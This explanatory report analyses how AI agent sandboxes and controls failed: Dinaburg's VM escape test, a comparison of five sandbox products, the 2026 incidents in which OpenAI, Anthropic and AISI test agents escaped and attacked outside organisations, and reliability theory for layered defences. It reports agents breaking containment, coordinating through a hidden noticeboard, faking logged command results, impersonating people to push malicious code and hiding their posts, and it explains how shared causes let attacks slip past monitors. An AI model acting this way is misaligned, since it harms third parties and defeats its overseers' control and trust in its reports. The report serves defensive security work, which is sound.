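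For the third round, Dinaburg also removed the QEMU features he didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours and abandoned several approaches before it succeeded. The host still ran Debian's kernel, so even this system wasn't fully up to date. One of the four flaws had a fix that Debian hadn't adopted because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security issue. The other three were zero-days. The agent used published flaws while they were available and found new ones when it needed them, so the benchmark's record of old flaws is a poor measure of what agents can do.

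Results from one tester on one machine are enough to show that an ordinary virtual machine doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee against this model, but too few to estimate how often it fails. An agent that escapes only half the time would escape twice in a row a quarter of the time. Dinaburg's rounds also used different software, so they weren't repeated trials of the same sandbox.

His set-up may also have helped the agent. He started the agent on the host, with a connection into the virtual machine, because he expected crashes. He could inspect the final attack for cheating, but the agent may still have learned details of the host that it would have had to guess from inside the virtual machine. He also restarted the computer by hand whenever it froze. A real operator might do the same without knowing the cause, or might treat the freeze as a warning and stop the agent.

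Some defences worked. The agent found a known flaw in the host's print server, but a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can open stopped it from reading the secret file. It also found a flaw in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it because the virtual machine ran without a display. When Dinaburg moved the agent to Firecracker, virtual-machine software with far fewer features, it used more kernel flaws to freeze the host but didn't escape. He thinks it might have escaped with more time. The latest Linux source already had fixes for all those kernel flaws.

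### Five sandbox products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that run code for agents. Each uses a different engine to isolate that code, and QEMU isn't one of them. The researchers checked what code in the sandbox could reach, counted published flaws and looked at how quickly each product adopted fixes, but they didn't try to break out.

To compare attack surfaces, they chose 14 operating-system features involved in past attacks and counted how many were reachable from each sandbox. The table also shows how many flaws published in the two years to May 2026 could help an attacker reach the host.

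| Product | Engine | Features reachable, out of 14 | Flaws that could allow escape | Updates to the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor, a second kernel in software | 5 | 0 | Follows the latest release |
| e2b, on the user's own servers | Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 7 | 2 | None for 399 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun, a small virtual machine | 11 | 0 | Every one to three months |
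| Daytona | runc, a container | 11 | 4 | Up to date |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, a small virtual machine | 12 | 1 | None for at least 471 days |

A feature that an attacker can reach may not be exploitable, and a small attack surface can still contain flaws. Firecracker lets its own process make only 55 kinds of request to the host's kernel, the shortest list the researchers could read, yet both of its flaws in this period could help an attacker reach the host. Nobody had published a complete takeover using either flaw.

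A sandbox may have no published flaws because nobody has looked for them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published flaws in libkrun, but they also found no independent study and no public fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs. They leave it out of their ranking of flaw records. Cloud Hypervisor had a fuzzing program for the component containing its one flaw that could allow escape, but the project's automatic checks only confirmed that the program compiled and never ran it. An outside auditor found the flaw by hand.

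Patching varied far more between products than between engines. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but Arrakis was 12 releases behind on its engine and lacked fixes for two serious flaws. A user who chose Arrakis because a virtual machine is stronger than a container would have got an engine more than a year out of date. Daytona, the only one of the five products that uses an ordinary container, had all the relevant fixes.

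Daytona was up to date, but it weakens its containers by starting every one in a privileged mode that turns off several of Linux's protections. A privileged container is one of SandboxEscapeBench's level-1 scenarios, and 11 of the 13 models with published results escaped from it in all five runs. Daytona runs its containers inside another container, so an agent that broke out might not reach the host, but it would have got through one layer of isolation in minutes.

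gVisor's developers often fix flaws without announcing them. For the four most recent ones, users of the latest version had the fix between five and fifteen months before the public notice. This protects anyone who always updates. It works badly for a company that installs only the updates marked as security fixes, because an agent that can recognise an unlabelled repair, as Dinaburg's did, can attack the older version before any warning appears.

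### Are virtual machines still good enough?

Dinaburg concludes that operators can no longer assume an ordinary virtual machine will contain an advanced agent. He would treat such an agent as an "advanced persistent threat", the security term for a skilled attacker who keeps trying for a long time. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Dinaburg's conclusion and agrees that "It won't work", but adds no evidence.

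Critics reply that virtual machines are sound in principle. A model can only exploit flaws that exist, and developers can use the same model to find them first. If developers fix those flaws and remove features that agents don't need, few flaws should eventually remain. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) also presents the test as a case for better maintenance.

Dinaburg and his critics recommend much the same repairs. Dinaburg himself suggests Firecracker and faster updates, along with fewer privileges, logging and active monitoring. The two sides differ over whether an operator can rely on the virtual machine after the repairs. The critics would spend the money on finding flaws and delivering fixes, and they think a well-maintained virtual machine could again be a dependable boundary. Dinaburg thinks the operator should plan for an escape by keeping valuable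 data and credentials off the host.

Whether a sandbox holds depends on both how many flaws it has and how well the agent can exploit them. Suppose a sandbox has 20 flaws, and an agent has an independent 5% chance of finding and exploiting each one within its budget. The agent then has a 64% chance of escaping. If developers remove ten of the flaws, that chance falls to 40%. But if the next model has a 20% chance of exploiting each remaining flaw, it will escape from the improved sandbox 89% of the time. Even against the weaker agent, developers would have to remove every flaw to get the chance of escape below 1%, because a single flaw leaves it at 5%.

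The critics' plan therefore works only if developers remove flaws faster than agents get better at finding them, and if users install the fixes. Developers have an advantage because one fix can protect every user. But Debian 12 and two of the five products were missing fixes that already existed, so Dinaburg's argument is stronger for virtual machines as people run them today. The critics may be right about well-maintained virtual machines with few features. The failed attack on Firecracker supports their view, though it was a single attempt.

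A sandbox's failure rate depends on the agent's skill and budget and on the state of the software. A 1% escape rate measured with one model may be far too low for a stronger model or a longer run. The measurement also goes out of date when someone publishes a new flaw, even if nothing inside the sandbox has changed. A formal proof holds regardless of the agent's skill or budget, but only for the code and assumptions it covers.

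Limits on running time and tokens are therefore security controls too. Dinaburg recommends limiting how long an agent can work and starting each job in a fresh environment, which deletes any partly built attack. These limits are much less useful if the agent already knows a flaw it can exploit, or if it can save notes for its next session.

Anyone who claims that a sandbox held should state the model, the budget, the software versions and the date of the test. Operators need to repeat the test whenever they change the model or learn of a relevant flaw.

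## Which controls failed when agents left their test environments in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations or people during tests of hacking ability. The testers had asked only for attacks on targets inside the test. All three had switched off some of the safeguards that come with released models, to measure what the models could do without them. The tests therefore relied more on containment, which failed in several ways.

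| Type of failure | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| No boundary where staff assumed one | Anthropic's tests with an outside partner |
| A flaw in the boundary | OpenAI's package mirror, and the kernel of one of its servers |
| A policy that allowed too much | Shared storage and web access at OpenAI, open internet access at AISI |
| An alarm that led to no action | OpenAI, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face |

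A patch can repair a flaw, but it can't add a boundary where none existed or stop staff from dismissing an alarm. Similarly, a better success rate would have helped in some of these cases but not others.

### A package mirror with a route to the internet

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a test that gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability and asks for a working attack on it. Each agent had its own container, with a shell and other tools but no direct internet access. The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store. The agents could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet, so the setup was a larger version of the coding agent's one-entry allowlist.

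According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, outbound network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect directly to the internet on 9 July, after it had taken full control of the virtual machine around its container. The agent then got out through Artifactory, using a flaw that was unknown at the time. Artifactory was there mainly to supply packages, but it had become part of the trusted computing base because the boundary held only if Artifactory had no such flaw.

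OpenAI had already repaired Artifactory once that week. On 5 and 6 July it replaced the whole installation after finding that agents had taken it over. It also revoked the agents' shared login, blocked the paths they had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

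A higher success rate wouldn't have helped much here, because Artifactory could have handled every legitimate request correctly and still had both flaws. The repairs removed the flaws OpenAI knew about, but untrusted agents could still send requests to a complicated program with its own internet connection, which was what had made those flaws dangerous. If staff had filled a mirror with approved packages and then disconnected it from the internet, an agent that took over the mirror couldn't have used it to get out. The drawback is that agents can't install a package that nobody foresaw they would need. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk work, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and another, independent set around the whole cluster.

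A second boundary failed on 19 July, when agents broke out of a container on one of OpenAI's servers. They exploited a recent, published flaw in the Linux kernel by adapting the public attack to that server. Similarly, the agent in Dinaburg's test used known flaws before it looked for new ones. The same day, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's password store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring as well as the boundary.

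### When the agents first got out

Accounts of the incident give different dates for the first exit. OpenAI's timeline resolves most of the disagreement, because it shows that agents got out through Artifactory both before and after it was rebuilt. The first exit was on 26 May, during training rather than an ExploitGym test. The first exit through the rebuilt Artifactory was at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The network controls blocked an agent on 9 July, after both of these exits, which may be why some accounts start on that date.

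| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to get out through Artifactory and failed | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team noticed forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | – |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
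| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Found the takeover and shut Artifactory down |
| 6–7 July | – | Rebuilt Artifactory and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and made the link to Hugging Face |

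The list describes the exit on 26 May as a way to reach arbitrary outside addresses, but it dates the first request to an arbitrary destination to 4 June, so the May route may have been narrower than described. Either way, agents had a working exit more than five weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Agents started from Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally made public. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories.

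### A noticeboard for 1,200 agents

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

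OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all used the same copy of Artifactory, and an agent that could install packages could also leave traces in its storage. In May, agents began using this storage as a noticeboard, leaving notes for one another in files with the login OpenAI had given them. After the rebuild, they put their messages in folder names. METR notes that this took only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install packages. No control malfunctioned, but the policy allowed too much. The noticeboard also resembles Lampson's covert channel. Separate, read-only storage for each agent would have removed this particular noticeboard, even if the agents behaved no better.

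Impossible tasks, which give an agent no legitimate solution to stop at, drove much of the activity. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the noticeboard. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30–40%, so models may have solved some of those in unintended ways.

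OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected a checker to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They attacked another company to get round this safeguard. OpenAI hadn't installed such a checker, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

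METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% took part in the attack, and a containment system would have scored at least 96.5% if each agent were counted separately. That score would have meant little, because a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face logins and, the next day, the first way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their files. It posted both discoveries on the noticeboard. Of the 533 agents that had been on the noticeboard for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

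Better conduct by the agents could still have made a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its released products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied in July, and each agent had decided independently, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. They would have had far fewer discoveries to build on, and the attack might never have got going. But one agent was enough to get out of the sandbox, and one was enough for the first theft of data.

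### An alarm that changed nothing

On 27 June, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert because something in the research environment was probing the network for open services. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and discovered that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and reach other systems. OpenAI's on-call response staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't name anyone more senior who made or approved that decision. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

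The responders may understandably have found a network probe less alarming than they would have elsewhere, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. But the responders had seen agents use a shared service to go beyond their own containers, which was not part of the test.

What they had learned doesn't seem to have been shared widely. When Artifactory failed on 4 July and a new alert led to the discovery of the takeover, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the noticeboard or understand its importance. OpenAI repaired the software and approved a restart on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

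A more accurate detector wouldn't have changed the outcome on 27 June, since the existing one worked. Suppose monitoring catches 90% of dangerous runs and staff stop half of those, so that 45% of dangerous runs are stopped. Raising the detection rate to 99% would increase that to only 49.5%, but if staff stopped 90% of the runs they were warned about, it would rise to 81% with the old detector.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now pages staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. Pausing when staff are unsure applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to human decisions. Each false alarm can now interrupt legitimate research, which could create pressure to raise the alert threshold.

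OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though it is easier to detect an incident after studying it. It is also unclear whether the team would have acted on the page, since staff had two weeks' warning in June.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were probably the intruders until 20 July, after an alert about an attack on its own systems.

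### What METR could not assess

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. The agreed terms did not allow them to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The terms also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

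METR's work therefore supports the numbers of agents and the account of how they cooperated. The information about the intended boundary, the alert on 27 June and the decision to continue comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI had good reason to get these details right, and they are unflattering to it, but no outsider has publicly confirmed them.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR warns that they made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and could have misled the investigators without anyone noticing.

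The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. In about 7% of them, an agent had faked the result of a command, so the record didn't match what the computer had done. All the fakes METR found were small experiments, and the agents' preparations remained visible. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless OpenAI means that a reader of the full log could still find the preparations. Either way, Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about altered records applies.

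### A closed environment that was open

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The oldest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

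All six runs used environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run hacking tests. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about the set-up had left the machines with a live connection and no boundary for the models to defeat.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
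- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach the intended one, and broke into an application belonging to one company.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This low rate is a poor measure of the isolation because it mostly reflects how rarely a model went onto the internet and attacked something. The boundary was missing whether or not a model took advantage of its absence. A tester could have discovered the problem by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. Anthropic lists checking every internet path before testing among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with live monitoring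 and a closer reading of the logs.

The models' judgement gave little protection. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but continued. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself again that everything was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. The internal model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

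Anthropic's prompt probably made this worse. A model told that it has no internet access has some reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. One misunderstanding about the set-up both removed the network limit and misled the model about where it was, which makes it a common-cause failure. Anthropic thinks a prompt with a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That would have been an easy improvement, but a network limit would have stopped all six runs.

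Anthropic says its models used an open path to the internet, while OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This is a fair account of how the models got onto the internet, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after identifying the target as real.

### Open internet access on purpose

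AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. The test compared seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

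These results measure how agents behave without a network boundary, so they can't show how often such a boundary fails. AISI kept the agents in virtual machines to protect its own systems. None escaped, but none tried to, so the test provides almost no evidence of how strong those virtual machines were.

The results give some idea of how often an agent might misbehave when nothing stops it. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. If each run used only one model, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. The other five models did not overstep in their 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each. A model that oversteps in one run out of ten would still have a 39% chance of completing nine runs without overstepping.

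Even these rough rates should be interpreted cautiously, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. The rates were measured on a hard hacking task with the safeguards off, and an agent that sorts invoices would presumably behave quite differently.

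Better-behaved models would have taken fewer of these actions, but AISI could have prevented most of the harm it feared with a narrower network policy. The agents needed to download tools, but not to create accounts, post messages or submit code. A proxy that allowed downloads from GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, but blocked any request to change something there would have stopped the agents from creating fake identities on it. An ordinary allowlist of addresses would not have stopped them, because GitHub is an obvious source of tools and would have been on the list. Claude Cowork's allowlist had the same weakness.

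AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. The first unsanctioned actions came four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its simulated networks.

Its response to the alarm was much faster than OpenAI's in June. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then the agents had been contacting strangers and posting code for up to three days, because nobody had set up monitoring of their actions during the test.

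## Do several imperfect controls add up to a reliable one?

In several of the 2026 incidents, there was little else to stop an agent once it got past one control. The usual remedy is defence in depth. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, describes this as using diverse defences, so that if one is inadequate, another prevents a full breach.

Several imperfect controls can add up to a reliable one if their misses are independent. Suppose two layers check the coding agent's commands, and each misses 1% of the harmful ones. With independent misses, the second layer misses 1% of the 1% that got past the first, so only 0.01% get through both. A third layer of the same quality would bring that down to one in a million. The calculation fails if the commands that get past one layer are more likely than other harmful commands to get past the next.

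### What one shared cause does

A common-cause failure requires both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that exposes two or more components to it, according to *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022). If the cause is a kernel flaw, two controls are coupled by running on that kernel. The nuclear industry led the work on this problem, and *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* (Rausand and Lundteigen) dates its first modelling guideline to 1975.

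The simplest way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto choice, because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. The model has one extra number, β, which is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause that disables all of them at once. If each layer fails with probability q, then:

chance that both layers fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

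Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time (q) and 10% of those failures come from a shared cause (β). The shared cause then defeats both layers 0.1% of the time. Each layer also fails independently 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide 0.0081% of the time. In total, both layers fail together about 0.108% of the time, nearly eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent.

| Layers, each missing 1% | Independent | β = 10% | β = 1% |
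|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 0.020% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 0.0101% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% | 0.0100% |

A third layer exposed to the same cause barely helps, and adding more such layers can't bring the total below β × q. Two layers with a β of 1% are about five times as reliable as any number of layers with a β of 10%. An operator with two layers therefore usually gains more by removing their shared causes of failure than by adding another layer.

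ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* uses two computer disks to show that a shared cause can account for most double failures even when β is small. Each disk fails an average of 0.017 times a year, and 8% of those failures (β = 0.08) come from overheating that destroys both disks. If nobody replaces a failed disk during the year, overheating accounts for about 85% of the cases in which both are lost.

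The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every layer or none. Engineers also often estimate β from a checklist about the design. The 10% used here is only an illustration.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. Programmers once hoped that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

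Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

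Some pairs were much worse than this average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them too, although less than one shared failure would be expected if their failures had been independent. The Californian program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginian one. But it shared none of the 53 failures of a different Virginian program, so at least one of those two was right on every input.

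Several students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, could also cause failures on the same inputs.

Extra versions still helped. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for groups of three that vote. The groups' rate is about 18 times lower, but it would have been about 0.0001% if the programs had failed independently.

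Critics blamed the result on casual programming methods. Knight and Leveson answer that failures were also not independent in a NASA-led study of 20 programs written with a method close to the critics' own. In that study, having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. The 1986 experiment used small programs written by students, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other software. The gain itself seems dependable, since Strigini (2007) writes in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* that all the empirical evidence shows diversity offering some protection.

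Language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them again. For instance, a company could ask a model for three versions of its network proxy. If one model writes all three, they may well share more misunderstandings than the 27 students' programs did.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

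Eckhardt and Lee proposed an explanation in 1985, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) sets it out in detail. Some inputs are harder for most programmers to handle correctly, so the teams' programs will tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams have no contact.

The same reasoning applies to security layers. Suppose 2% of attacks are hard to recognise, and each of two layers misses half of those and none of the others. Each layer has a miss rate of 1%. Even if the layers judge each attack independently, both will miss a quarter of the hard ones. That is 0.5% of all attacks, or 50 times what simple multiplication gives. In general:

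chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across attacks

Unless every attack is equally hard to catch, layers built in the same way will miss the same attacks more often than they would if their failures were independent.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the theory to versions built by different methods and shows that using different methods reduces joint failures. A covariance replaces the variance and measures how far the two layers tend to miss the same attacks. It can be negative, as when one layer misses half of a certain 2% of attacks and the other misses half of a different 2%. Each layer then misses 1% of all attacks, but no attack gets past both.

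Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, conclude that the two best intrusion detectors may not make the best pair, because they may miss the same attacks. A buyer needs each detector's miss rate for each type of attack, because an overall average doesn't show which attacks it misses. Each layer should be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

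### What an agent's controls have in common

Controls on an agent often share more than their operators realise.

| Shared component | What can fail together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel | The command filter and the file and network limits | Enforce the network limit on another machine |
| One proxy | Network policy, file policy and the inspection of tool results | Put a separate firewall behind the proxy |
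| One model | The agent's own restraint and the monitor that reviews its actions | Use another model, and fixed rules where possible |
| One evaluation contractor | The isolation of a test and what staff believe about it | Have other people check the isolation before each run |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code and Cowork use the arrangement in the proxy row, sending tool calls through proxies that enforce the network and file policies and can also inspect what the tools return. One flaw in such a proxy could disable several checks that look separate on a diagram. The contractor row refers to Anthropic's tests with an outside partner.

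A monitor that runs on the agent's own model probably shares many of its blind spots. Text that persuades the agent that an action is legitimate may persuade the monitor too, especially if the monitor reads the agent's own explanation. METR saw a hint of this at OpenAI, where the agents it used to read transcripts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. We can't estimate β from that observation, but its value matters. Claude Code's classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions. Adding a second classifier with the same miss rate would reduce that to 2.9% if the two were independent, but only to about 9% if half of each classifier's misses had a shared cause.

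A monitor from another developer should share fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't be fully independent either, because prompt injections often transfer between models. It can also be inexpensive to run. Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can inspect tool results, because it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning.

The hardest shared cause of failure to remove is an attacker who looks for one input that passes every layer. Suppose two fixed filters both let through the same one in 10,000 commands. A blind search takes about 10,000 tries to find such a command, which then passes both filters every time, just as it would pass a single filter.

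An attacker who can tell which control stopped an attempt may not need 10,000 tries. If two filters check separate parts of an attack, and each passes one variation in 100, the attacker can vary the first part until it passes, then keep it and vary the second, which takes about 200 tries on average. Operators can make this harder by not revealing which control refused a request, but honest users will then find errors harder to understand.

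In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee, the model's training and the defences around the model all depended on whether the request looked legitimate, so the attacker only had to make it look legitimate to get past every layer.

### Layers that differ in kind

The best way to lower β is to choose layers that fail for different reasons, such as a classifier that evaluates the request and a network limit that checks only the destination.

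Where a control runs matters as much as what it checks. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, four of which run in the guest, the operating system inside the virtual machine. Those four count as one layer against an agent that takes complete control of the guest. Anthropic deliberately keeps them minimal because it relies on the other two, which the host enforces, for the rest of the isolation. All six still depend on the host, which is why an attack on the hypervisor is so serious.

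Keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects them even if every control inside it fails. But if the credentials are on the host, this protection still depends on the virtual machine, because an agent that escapes may find them there. Keeping them on a separate machine that makes the authorised requests removes that dependence.

Detection differs from both because it can work after another control has failed. It doesn't have to recognise the successful attack if it recognises an earlier failed attempt. In Dinaburg's test of a virtual machine, automatically ending the run the first time the host froze would have prevented the agent's later attempts.

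Detection counts as a layer only if it triggers an automatic shutdown. Littlewood and colleagues describe a design for industrial plants in which two separate channels check for danger and either can shut the plant down on its own. Knight and Leveson describe an older railway system in the Gothenburg area that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. An agent's operator can do the same by letting any one monitor cut the network connection. If three independent monitors each miss 1% of attacks, one attack in a million gets past all three. If stopping the agent requires two of the three to detect the attack, the miss rate is about 300 times higher. Letting one monitor act alone causes more false stops, but these are usually tolerable for an agent, unlike for an aircraft in flight.

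### When every part must work

Defence in depth assumes that an attacker has to defeat every layer, but in many parts of an agent system a single failure is enough for an attack to succeed.

Suppose, for example, that each site on an allowlist has a 1% chance of offering some way to send data to a stranger. If the chances are independent, a list of ten sites has a 9.6% chance of including at least one such site, and a list of twenty has an 18% chance. Extra copies of a password add risk in the same way, since a thief needs only one.

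An alarm also depends on every step working. Someone or something must notice the attack, raise the alert, decide to act and stop the agent. If each step works 95% of the time, the alarm works only 81% of the time, and adding an approval step lowers that further. OpenAI's alert in June 2026 failed at the decision to act, after the first two steps had worked.

Defence in depth and securing the weakest link are rules of secure design that suit different arrangements, although Dr. Dobb's points out that they may seem to contradict each other. Defence in depth applies when an attacker must get past every layer, because a strong layer can then make up for a weak one. If any single failure is enough for an attack to succeed, the weakest part largely determines how secure the system is, and removing a part helps more than adding one.

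The same components can belong to either arrangement, depending on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites. If attackers try to knock the servers out, one survivor may be enough to keep the service going. But if corrupting a single server could subvert the whole set, having 13 would give an attacker 13 places to try. Groups of agents can have this weakness, as OpenAI's did when one agent's discoveries reached hundreds of others. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) recommend checking before deployment whether one agent's failure could cause the agents that depend on it to fail.

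### Can an extra layer make things worse?

Sceptics object that every new layer is more software, with its own flaws. Knight and Leveson acknowledge the same risk in hardware, where redundancy can make a system less reliable because more components can fail.

Whether this matters depends on what a flaw in the new layer allows. If the flaw only lets an attack through, the operator is no worse off than without the layer. But if the layer has access of its own, like a monitoring tool with administrator rights or a proxy connected to the internet, an attacker who takes it over may be able to get round the other layers, as agents did with OpenAI's package mirror.

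The beta-factor example shows how much of this risk is worth accepting. With β at 10%, adding a third layer exposed to the same shared cause lowers the failure rate from 0.1081% to 0.1001%, so the layer makes the system less safe if it has more than about a one in 12,500 chance of giving an attacker a new way round everything else. A third layer that also misses 1% of attacks but is independent of the other two lowers the rate to about 0.001%, so it would be worth adding even if that chance were one in 1,000.

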